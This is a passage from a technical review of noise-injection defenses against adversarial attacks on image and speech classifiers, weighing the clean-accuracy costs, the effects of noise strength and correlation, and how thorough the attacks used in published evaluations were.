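This does not contradict the theorem from 2020, because here the attacker is not penalized for changing pictures. The argument covers only two classes, and the deterministic classifier needs many passes to estimate $p(x)$. But the argument shows that noise helps by making $p(x)$ change slowly as the picture changes, and a classifier can use that smoothness without drawing its final answer at random.

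*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves that random and deterministic classifiers have the same lowest achievable error when no attacker alters the inputs. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) identifies conditions under which random classifiers do better in a related problem, where people change their own data to get a favorable decision.

For networks with injected noise, the 2021 theorem by Pinot and colleagues is the more useful result, because it limits the damage an attack can do for a given amount of noise. On CIFAR-10, their networks reached more than 82% clean accuracy and a guaranteed 45% against L2 perturbations of size 0.5, which covers per-pixel changes of about 2.3/255 in images this small. They also note that a classifier answering completely at random would perfectly satisfy their definition of robustness, since no attack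 could change the distribution of its answers.

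## What noise costs in clean accuracy

Noise strong enough to hide an adversarial perturbation also hides some of the detail a classifier needs to recognize an unaltered image. VOneResNet50 reaches 71.7% clean accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.6% for ResNet50. When Dapello and colleagues retrained VOneResNet50 without noise in 2020, its clean accuracy rose by 2.6 points. The noise therefore causes about two-thirds of the 3.9-point gap, and the fixed V1 filters and cell types cause the rest.

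Removing the noise also cost the network 30.6 points of white-box accuracy. Whether the noise is worth its price depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose that attackers alter a share $a$ of the pictures, that every error is equally harmful, and that noise costs $C$ points on clean pictures and gains $G$ points on attacked ones. Noise then raises overall accuracy only if

$$a > \frac{C}{C+G}$$

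The table applies this to three defenses from earlier sections. The last column is the share of pictures that attackers would have to alter before the accuracy a defense gains on altered pictures made up for the accuracy it loses on clean ones.

| Defense | Attack | Clean accuracy lost | Robust accuracy gained | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in VOneResNet50 | Six weak attacks | 2.6 points | 30.6 points | 8% |
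| Adversarial training of ResNet50 | Six weak attacks | 13.2 points | 35.9 points | 27% |
| V1 noise in a small CIFAR-10 network | PGD at ε = 8/255 | 5.8 points | 8.5 points | 40% |

The clean accuracy VOneResNet50 loses to noise looks minor next to the robustness it gains because the perturbations are so small. At 4/255, where the network is close to chance, noise would still lower clean accuracy by 2.6 points and add almost no robustness. The break-even shares for the noisy networks are also probably too low, since a better attack could only reduce the gain.

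### A full curve from a wavelet network

Su and Kempe measured how the loss of clean accuracy changes as the noise gets stronger. They trained their scattering-transform network on CIFAR-10 at several levels of constant-variance noise and tested it with the same PGD attack as on the V1 model, at ε = 8/255.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | Share of clean accuracy kept |
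|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.4% | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 56.3% | 20.7% | 37% |
| 0.15 | 50.8% | 24.0% | 47% |
| 0.2 | 46.1% | 24.8% | 54% |
| 0.35 | 36.0% | 23.0% | 64% |

Raising the noise from 0 to 0.1 lowers clean accuracy by 20.2 points and raises accuracy under attack by 20.7 points, so it improves overall accuracy only if more than about 49% of pictures are attacked. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers clean accuracy by another 10 points and raises accuracy under attack by only 4. Beyond 0.2, both fall. The noise level at which accuracy under attack peaks is uncertain because the results at 0.15 and 0.2 are so close, but the drop at 0.35 is larger than the variation between training runs.

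The last column rises from top to bottom. As noise increases, an attack can overturn a smaller share of the network's correct answers. But the network also gets fewer answers right without an attack, and eventually this loss outweighs the gain, so accuracy under attack falls.

Su and Kempe's adversarially trained network had 58.1% accuracy on clean images and 31.5% under PGD, both higher than any noisy wavelet network in the table. Adding noise, however, requires much less computation during training.

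The same amount of noise can lower clean accuracy by very different amounts in different networks. When Su and Kempe added constant Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.35 to the V1 model, its clean accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, from 64.4% to 63.0%, but it gained no robustness to PGD. The same noise lowered the wavelet network's clean accuracy by 40 points. One likely reason for the difference is that the V1 stage produces about 524,000 responses for each picture and the wavelet stage about 15,600, so the layers after the V1 stage can average out far more of the noise. The two stages may also produce responses of different sizes, which would make the same noise relatively weaker in one of them.

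### Why robustness peaks and then falls

With no noise, PGD reduces a ten-class network's accuracy to nearly zero. With unlimited noise, the picture has no influence on the answer, so the network scores 10% on both clean and attacked pictures. If some intermediate noise level gives more than 10% under attack, robust accuracy must peak and then fall as the noise grows.

In 2021, Dapello and colleagues studied the cases between these extremes. They used PGD with 64 steps and 64 gradient samples per step to attack their small CIFAR-10 VOneNets, trained with different amounts of noise. As the noise increased, clean accuracy fell, while accuracy under attack first rose and then fell.

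They traced this to two kinds of overlap. More noise makes the network's responses to an attacked picture overlap more with its responses to the original, which protects the network, but it also makes the responses to different classes overlap more.

They measured the merging of classes with manifold capacity, which is higher when a linear classifier can separate the clouds more easily. If the clouds' centers are in random positions, the capacity $\alpha$ depends approximately on one number, the cloud's width $w$:

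$$\frac{1}{\alpha} \approx \int_{-\infty}^{w} (w-t)^2\,\varphi(t)\,dt$$

Here $\varphi$ is the standard normal density, and the width $w$ is the cloud's radius times the square root of its number of dimensions. Capacity is 2 at $w = 0$, about 0.52 at $w = 1$, 0.20 at $w = 2$ and 0.10 at $w = 3$. In the CIFAR-10 networks, more noise widened the clouds of single pictures and of whole classes, and capacity fell for both.

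The speech network behaved the same way. Dapello and colleagues doubled the noise repeatedly, from a standard deviation of about 0.03 to 0.5. Accuracy under attack was highest at 0.125, the level they adopted, both at the main perturbation budget and averaged over all the budgets they tried. At 0.5, the average output of the cochlear model was 0.28 times the noise. Class capacity fell as the noise grew, until the network could no longer identify the words.

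With Poisson-like noise, the CIFAR-10 networks' accuracy under attack rose and then leveled off without falling. Dapello and colleagues suggest this is because each unit's noise depends on its response. A unit that does not respond has no noise, so even a very noisy network probably still preserves information about which filters matched nothing in the image.

The worst-case formula by Cohen and colleagues combines the two kinds of overlap, using the clean accuracy $p$ and the ratio $u/\sigma$, where $u$ is the total shift that the attack causes in the responses and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Stronger noise makes $u/\sigma$ smaller, which raises the result, but it also lowers $p$. The shift matters most when the noise is weak, but once the noise is strong, $u/\sigma$ is already small and the loss of clean accuracy matters more. With Su and Kempe's clean accuracies and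 a shift of 0.1, the formula gives the following values.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Formula with $u = 0.1$ | Measured under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 20.7% |
| 0.15 | 26% | 24.0% |
| 0.2 | 28% | 24.8% |
| 0.35 | 26% | 23.0% |

The formula puts the peak in the right place, but the shift of 0.1 was chosen here to fit the results, not measured, so the match is not evidence that overlap alone protects the network. At ε = 8/255, an attacker can change a CIFAR-10 picture by up to about 1.7 in L2 norm, so the responses probably shift by much more than 0.1. The network may resist the attack because its later layers learned during training to ignore most of that shift.

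A weak attack could also distort the curve. Su and Kempe averaged 10 gradient samples at every noise level, although stronger noise usually takes more samples to average out. Robust accuracy is therefore more likely to be overstated at 0.35 than at 0.1, and a thorough attack might move the peak toward weaker noise. One-step FGSM lowered accuracy by 3.7 points less than PGD at 0.1 and by 1.0 point less at 0.35. The smaller gap at 0.35 may mean that PGD's extra steps helped little with such noisy gradients, or that the loss was so close to linear that one step was enough.

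The best noise level also depends on the threat. Preble and colleagues varied the noise in a small network that classifies pictures of clothing, using noise with correlations that matched the effects of an attack. At ε = 0.1 (about 26/255), accuracy under Auto-PGD was 55% with a noise variance of 2.0 per unit and 45% with 0.5. Under moderate motion blur, accuracy was 64% with the stronger noise and 70% with the weaker. Stronger noise also lowered clean accuracy. They don't report the number of gradient samples in their methods section, so noisier gradients may account for part of the 10-point gain under attack.

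### Getting clean accuracy back by removing the randomness

The obvious way to recover clean accuracy is to run the network several times on each picture and combine the answers. *Stochastic Security* (2020), a paper on a defense that makes random changes to a picture before classifying it, describes the result as a new classifier:

$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}_{T}\left[f(T(x))\right]$$

Here $T$ is the random change and $f$ is an ordinary classifier. $F$ is deterministic because it averages over all possible draws of $T$. The paper argues that evaluators should attack $F$ itself, using enough draws to approximate it well, and notes that they typically use only 10 to 30.

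The effect of averaging on robustness depends on how the correct answers are spread over pictures and noise draws. If a two-class network is right on 60% of draws for every clean picture and on 40% for every attacked one, a vote over 101 passes, as in the earlier example, raises clean accuracy to 98% and cuts robust accuracy to 2%. If the correct answers under attack all come from pictures that the network gets right on every draw, voting doesn't change robust accuracy. This may be why voting hardly affected the robustness of the networks that Däubener and Fischer tested. It could reduce the robustness of VOneNets more because their noise is stronger, but the published results on VOneNets come from single passes.

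Training can also teach a network to ignore the noise. Gao and colleagues (2022) described the resulting trade-off for random changes to the input in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*. In the extreme case, the output is the same for every noise draw:

$$f(x, \eta) = f(x, 0) \quad \text{for all } \eta$$

When a network's output no longer depends on the noise, the noise doesn't reduce clean accuracy. But it also can't hide a perturbation, and the gradient is the same for every draw, so an attacker needs only one. The attacker faces an ordinary deterministic network. As a network approaches this state, its clean accuracy improves, but it loses the protection that randomness provided at test time.

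Some of the protection from noise inside a network can survive. More than half of VOneResNet50's gain survived in the noise-off test. A network that ignores random changes to all the units in a layer must also be fairly insensitive to small deliberate changes there, as the inequality for noise-trained networks showed. Randomly resizing a picture has no comparable benefit, because a network can learn to ignore the picture's size and still be fooled by small changes to its pixels.

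### Pooling in the brain

The brain can also average out noise by combining spikes from many neurons or looking for longer. The VOneBlock's settings give a rough idea of how much this would help. A V1 neuron that fires an average of 0.324 spikes in 25 milliseconds has a mean response only 0.57 times the standard deviation of its Poisson noise. The table shows how that ratio grows with pooling.

| What the reader of the signal combines | Average response divided by noise |
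|---|---|
| One neuron for 25 ms | 0.57 |
| One neuron for 200 ms | 1.6 |
| 100 neurons for 200 ms, independent noise | 16 |
| 100 neurons for 200 ms, noise correlation of 0.1 | 4.9 |
| Any number of neurons for 200 ms, noise correlation of 0.1 | At most 5.1 |

Pooling would therefore let the brain recognize ordinary pictures accurately despite very noisy neurons. It would also make tiny perturbations easier to detect, as averaging several passes does in a network. If neural noise protects people against such perturbations, the protection should be strongest when they see a picture only briefly.

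Noise that neurons share limits both effects, and looking longer may not help much if that noise comes from slow changes in arousal or attention. Shared noise could therefore keep hiding a perturbation even after extensive pooling, but only if it changes the responses in the same direction as the perturbation. It would then also hide real differences between objects in that direction.

These figures come from a Poisson model, and real neurons may combine their inputs less efficiently. Viewing time may also have little effect on robustness. When Dapello and colleagues varied the VOneBlock's simulated window from 25 to 200 milliseconds, white-box accuracy changed only slightly, although relative noise is almost two-thirds lower at 200 milliseconds than at 25.

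### Later V1 models without noise

Some later networks with a V1 front end avoid the loss in clean accuracy by leaving out the noise. Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, tested whether the VOneBlock's filters have to match the measured properties of V1 neurons. They compared a version with filters drawn from the biological distributions to one with filters drawn uniformly from the same range, and removed the noise generator to make the comparison easier.

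An ordinary ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and 64-by-64-pixel images, reached 57.7% clean accuracy, compared with 56.6% with the biological filters and 55.7% with the uniform ones. The biological filters therefore lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points, close to the 1.3-point drop for the noise-free V1 model on ImageNet. On images with common corruptions, the biological version's accuracy was about 8% higher than ResNet18's in relative terms. For example, it correctly classified 22.8% of images with added Gaussian noise, compared with 19.4% for ResNet18.

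Piper and colleagues also removed the noise in 2024, when they adapted the VOneBlock to Tiny ImageNet, and gave no reason. Their noise-free VOneBlock lowered clean accuracy by 0.65 points in a ResNet18 and by 2.0 points in VGG16, an older network. With their retina model placed in front of the VOneBlock, the total loss was 2.3 points in ResNet18 and 1.5 in VGG16. The two together improved ResNet18's accuracy on damaged images by about 18% in relative terms.

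Removing the noise in 2020 had improved accuracy on both clean and damaged images, so leaving it out makes sense for networks meant to cope with blur, fog and compression. But neither of these later studies reports results under adversarial attack, and their gains on damaged images are not evidence of adversarial robustness.

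## Whether the statistics of the noise matter

The VOneBlock copies the strength of V1's noise and approximates the rule that variance equals the mean, but it leaves out the correlations between neurons. Researchers have since varied all three features. Robustness seems to depend heavily on the strength of the noise and little on the variance rule. Correlated noise looks promising, but the attacks used to test it may have been too weak.

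### Poisson-like noise against constant noise

In 2021, Dapello and colleagues compared the original VOneResNet50, which has Poisson-like noise, with a version that had constant-variance Gaussian noise. They attacked both on 5,000 ImageNet pictures, using 64 PGD steps and 8 gradient samples per step. The Gaussian version was only marginally less robust, and they concluded that the improvement in robustness does not require Poisson-like noise. Stronger noise does not explain the similar robustness, because the Gaussian version's responses varied less. At the noisy stage, the manifold capacity for repeated responses to one clean picture, which is higher when the responses vary less, was 0.27 with Gaussian noise and 0.13 with Poisson-like noise.

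Su and Kempe seem to have found the opposite on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The table gives their results for the V1 model and the size of each kind of noise, calculated from its formula.

| Noise in the V1 model | Standard deviation, silent unit | Standard deviation, response of 1 | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson-like, scaled to V1 firing rates | 0.76 | 1.85 | 58.7% | 9.5% |
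| Variance equal to the response, no scaling | 0 | 1 | 63.4% | 0.7% |
| Constant | 0.35 | 0.35 | 63.0% | 0.01% |
| Constant | 0.10 | 0.10 | 63.9% | 0.05% |
| None | 0 | 0 | 64.4% | 0.9% |

Su and Kempe take this as evidence that both the scaling and the dependence on the response are necessary. But the noise that worked was also by far the strongest. Even in a silent unit, it was more than twice as large as the strongest constant noise they tried, and at a response of 1 it was five times as large. Relative to the noise, the same attack therefore moved the responses at least twice as far in the constant-noise network. Only the original noise lowered clean accuracy by more than 1.5 points, which also suggests that it was stronger. A fair test would need constant noise with a standard deviation of 1 or 2, which Su and Kempe did not try on the V1 model.

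Their wavelet network allows a fairer comparison. Noise with a variance equal to the response gave 58.6% clean accuracy and 4.1% under PGD, while constant noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gave 56.3% and 20.7%. Constant noise gave about five times the accuracy under attack, with clean accuracy only 2.3 points lower. One possible reason is that when the variance equals the response, units with weak responses have almost no noise to hide an attack. The true gap could be even wider. With response-dependent noise, the derivative contains a term $\eta/(2\sqrt{z})$, which becomes very large as the response $z$ approaches zero, so the attacker's gradients may have been poor and the 4.1% too high.

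Overall, there is little reason to think that the Poisson-like form is what makes a VOneNet robust.

### Noise that pooling cannot remove

The later layers of a VOneNet can average away each unit's independent noise, but they could not average away shared noise that moves the responses in the same direction as the perturbation.

Neuroscientists worked this out for a brain area that has to detect a small change in a stimulus. Let $f'$ be the vector of rates at which the neurons' average responses change with the stimulus, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the noise, which records how much each neuron varies and how much each pair varies together. The linear Fisher information, $I = f'^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}f'$, measures how precisely a weighted sum of the responses can reveal the change. In 2014, Moreno-Bote and colleagues considered noise with an extra component along $f'$, so that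 $\Sigma = \Sigma_0 + c\,f'f'^{\top}$. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* gives their result as

$$I = \frac{I_0}{1 + c\,I_0}$$

where $I_0$ is the information without the extra component. However many neurons there are, $I$ cannot exceed $1/c$. If each neuron adds 0.1 to $I_0$ and $c$ is 0.01, then 100 neurons give 9.1 units of information, 10,000 give 91, and a million give 99.9.

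The same algebra applies to an attack. Let $u$ be the vector of shifts that the attack causes in the units, and let $d_0$ be the size of that shift measured against the independent noise. Now add shared noise that pushes all the units back and forth along $u$, with a standard deviation of $s$ times the attack's own shift. The total shift, measured against all the noise, becomes

$$d = \frac{d_0}{\sqrt{1 + s^2 d_0^2}} < \frac{1}{s}$$

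In the earlier example, an attack that shifted each of the VOneBlock's 1.6 million units by 1% of its noise standard deviation had a $d_0$ of about 13, which left almost no guaranteed accuracy. With $s = 1$, $d$ drops to just under 1, and a network that is right on 90% of noise draws is guaranteed to stay right on at least 61%. The shared noise would add only 0.01% to the variance of each unit.

Defenders cannot exploit this so easily, because the attacker chooses $u$ after seeing the network and can choose a different $u$ for each picture. The shared noise has to cover every direction that a small pixel change could produce. Some of those directions also separate classes, so noise along them lowers clean accuracy.

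Noise added to the pixels passes through the same filters as the perturbation, so it covers every direction in which the perturbation can change activity in later layers. This is why adding units to those layers does not weaken the guarantee from randomized smoothing. The brain may have a similar kind of noise. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* explains that noise in the sensory input follows the same pathway as the signal and so creates correlations that limit information. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* (Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues, 2021) reported signatures of such correlations.

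### Colored noise injection

An early attempt to use correlated noise in a defense extended parametric noise injection (PNI), which combines adversarial training with trained noise levels. Zheltonozhskii, Baskin and colleagues (2020), in *Colored Noise Injection for Training Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, gave the noise in the weights the covariance

$$\Sigma = \Lambda + VV^{\top}$$

where $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix of independent variances and $V$ is a trained matrix with only five columns. All the correlations therefore come from five random numbers that many weights share. PNI is the special case without $V$.

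On CIFAR-10 with a 20-layer network, accuracy under 7-step PGD was 39.1% with adversarial training alone, 46.1% with independent noise and 48.8% with correlated noise. The correlated noise lowered clean accuracy from 82.8% to 78.5%. When the attacker built the adversarial examples on another network, adversarial training alone did best, with 58.8% accuracy, compared with 54.6% for independent noise and 54.1% for correlated noise. The noise helped only when the attacker built the examples on the noisy network itself.

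Zheltonozhskii and colleagues argued that their network does not rely on gradient obfuscation because its accuracy fell with larger attack budgets and more attack steps, leveling off at about 33%. Noisy gradients can produce both patterns, and the paper does not describe averaging gradients. Popovic and colleagues later found that PNI's apparent gain became a loss when the attack averaged 25 gradients. The 2.7-point gain that Zheltonozhskii and colleagues reported over PNI is therefore weak evidence that correlations in the noise helped.

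### Noise shaped like the effects of an attack

In June 2026, Preble and colleagues took the correlations directly from the effects of an attack. They used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothing, and a small network with three convolutional and three fully connected layers. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the trained network on clean and attacked versions of the training pictures, and record the responses of the second convolutional layer.
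2. Subtract the clean responses from the attacked ones, and compute the covariance matrix of the differences.
3. Add Gaussian noise with this covariance to the layer every time the network runs.
4. Freeze the layers up to the noise, and retrain the later ones on clean pictures.

They compared this "full" covariance with two simpler versions. The diagonal version keeps each unit's variance but drops the correlations, and the identity version gives every unit independent noise with the same variance. They rescaled all three to the same average variance per unit, a control that Su and Kempe's comparison lacked. The table gives the average accuracy over ten runs at ε = 0.16, or about 41/255, with a variance of 2.0 per unit. The Square attack is a black-box method that changes random square patches and keeps the changes that raise the loss.

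| Attack | Full covariance | Diagonal | Identity | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 50% | 39% | 35% | 16% |
| PGD | 35% | 13% | 9% | 0% |
| Auto-PGD | 33% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| Square (black-box) | 75% | 71% | 59% | 6% |

The paper's running text gives 55%, 34%, 24% and 0% for Auto-PGD at ε = 0.166. These figures roughly match the paper's results for ε = 0.10, so the text probably misstates the budget.

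Noise with the same variance in every unit can still be larger in some directions than in others. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units and an attack shifts their responses mainly along 10 directions. Identity noise spreads its variance evenly over all 1,000 directions, while full-covariance noise puts most of it into those 10, where its standard deviation is about ten times that of identity noise. The formula for $d$ favors this kind of noise.

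The benefit depended on where the noise was added. With noise in the first convolutional layer, accuracy under Auto-PGD at ε = 0.10 was 49% with full covariance, 56% with diagonal covariance and 50% with identity covariance. The first layer is the closest counterpart to the VOneBlock, so these results don't suggest that correlated noise would improve a VOneNet.

Preble and colleagues also computed the covariance from responses to pictures with random Gaussian pixel noise instead of from an attack. Against Auto-PGD at ε = 0.04, the network with this covariance kept 69% accuracy, compared with 72% for the covariance taken from the attack. At ε = 0.18 it did better, with 33% compared with 25%. This fits the idea that input noise, after passing through a network's filters, already points in many of the directions that an attacker can use.

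Adversarial training still did better, with 74% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.1 compared with 57% for full-covariance noise. Preble and colleagues also tried the method with a small vision transformer and CIFAR-10. At perturbation budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, full-covariance noise gave significantly higher accuracy under PGD than the simpler kinds of noise when they chose the best noise strength for each budget. They ran each setting only four times.

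### Whether the attacks averaged their gradients

The paper by Preble and colleagues does not describe gradient averaging in its main text or appendix. If the attacks used one noise draw per step, every white-box figure for a noisy network in the table is only an upper bound. The comparison between kinds of noise would also be doubtful. Full-covariance noise is strongest along the directions an attacker wants to use, so it may also disturb the gradient most, and averaging might lower the 33% by much more than the 4%.

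The methods section is also unclear about which network the attacker used to compute gradients. If it was the original noise-free network, the results measure how well adversarial examples transfer to a network with retrained later layers. Attacking the noisy network directly could be more effective.

The Square attack needs no gradients, but its results are inconclusive. It left much higher accuracy than the white-box attacks, so it gives a looser upper bound on robustness, and noise also makes it harder for Square to tell which random changes raised the loss. Correlations did matter less under Square, where full covariance was only 4 points ahead of diagonal noise. The paper refers to a code repository, and repeating the Auto-PGD test with up to several hundred gradient samples per step would show how much of full covariance's 25-point lead over diagonal noise is real.

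### Noisy spiking neurons under attack

Wang and colleagues add independent Gaussian noise to their spiking neurons. They also tested the noise without the loss term that pushes potentials away from the threshold, using CIFAR-100 and attacks at ε = 8/255. The second kind of training combines adversarial training with a penalty on the network's sensitivity.

| Training | Noise | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 40 steps |
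|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 71.4% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 70.6% | 8.1% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial, with penalty | No | 67.8% | 20.9% | 6.9% |
| Adversarial, with penalty | Yes | 68.1% | 25.2% | 9.1% |

After ordinary training, the noise gave almost no protection against PGD. After adversarial training it added 2.2 points, but the paper does not describe gradient averaging for this test, and averaging could easily remove so small a gain.

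Wang and colleagues describe averaging gradients in only one experiment, where the attack used three samples per step against a larger, adversarially trained network with their full method. They compared this network with a noise-free defense that also adds a penalty to adversarial training. Under Auto-PGD with 7 steps, the noisy network's accuracy was 18.9% and the noise-free network's was 14.5%. With 40 steps, the accuracies were 7.5% and 7.2%. Both were still falling at 40 steps, and three samples is very few, so a stronger attack might make the noisy network less accurate than the noise-free one.
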